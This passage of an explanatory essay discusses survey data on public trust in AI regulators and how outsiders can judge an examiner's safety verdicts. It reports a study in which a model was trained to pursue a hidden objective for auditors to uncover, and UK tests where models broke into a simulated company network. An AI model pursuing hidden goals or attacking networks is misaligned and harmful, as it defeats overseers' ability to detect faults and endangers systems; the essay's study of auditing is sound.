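| Ada Lovelace Institute, December 2025 | About 1,900 people in the UK | Do you support an independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement? Do you fear that the government will put its partnerships with big technology companies first? | Yes to the regulator: 89%; yes to the fear: 84% |
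| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Nearly 1,400 American adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI, and are businesses open enough about using it? | At least two-thirds said no to each |

All of these surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted since. Question wording clearly matters. When Pew and Ipsos surveyed Americans within a few months of each other, Pew got 44% and Ipsos got 31%. One likely reason is that Pew asked about the country and Ipsos about its government. Ipsos also uses online panels, which overrepresent educated urban people in countries such as India.

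Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI differs by party. In Pew's international survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Republicans are usually warier of regulation, so the gap probably reflects who was president. Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. An American agency could therefore lose many people's trust after an election even if its tests stayed the same.

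Differences between countries probably have similar causes. People who distrust their politicians in general, as many Greeks do, have little reason to trust them on AI. Indians' high trust doesn't show that India has better regulators, since the survey didn't measure whether that trust is deserved.

People who distrust AI labs may also distrust the government. In Pew's American survey, 62% doubted the government and 59% doubted companies. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% doubted both, and as many as 59% may have. A person can consistently think that labs have the wrong motives and that officials don't understand the technology. Similarly, the British respondents want a strong regulator but also expect the government to favour the companies.

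### When to rely on a verdict

A clean verdict from an examiner is evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new models have a serious fault, and that an examiner passes 90% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance that a model has a serious fault is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 7.7%

If the examiner passes 90% of faulty models too, the chance after a pass is still 20%, and people who feel reassured are mistaken.

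Giving examiners models with known faults is one way to measure their competence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A government could run such trials regularly and publish the scores. The public would then know how well examiners find faults, which it does not know now, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

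Most people can't judge a technical report, but they can notice whether an examiner admits things that weaken its own findings. In UK AISI's December tests, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that the institute had built to be very hard to attack. The institute said it had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). It also disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders took part, and its own configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

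Outsiders also need to know that the examiner could have published the opposite verdict. In late November the institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The public saw the warning because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, which another prime minister might not have done.

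An outsider has good reason to rely on a verdict if the examiner tested the version people use, has a measured record of finding faults, and can publish bad news without permission from the lab or a minister. It also helps if a second examiner, funded by someone else, gets the same result. UK AISI's findings of faults already deserve a good deal of trust, because labs have every reason to challenge them. When the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can conclude very little, because it may have found nothing, found something secret or never received the model. A public list of which released models each lab had submitted, and when, would at least show whether the institute had received a model, without revealing how it tests them.
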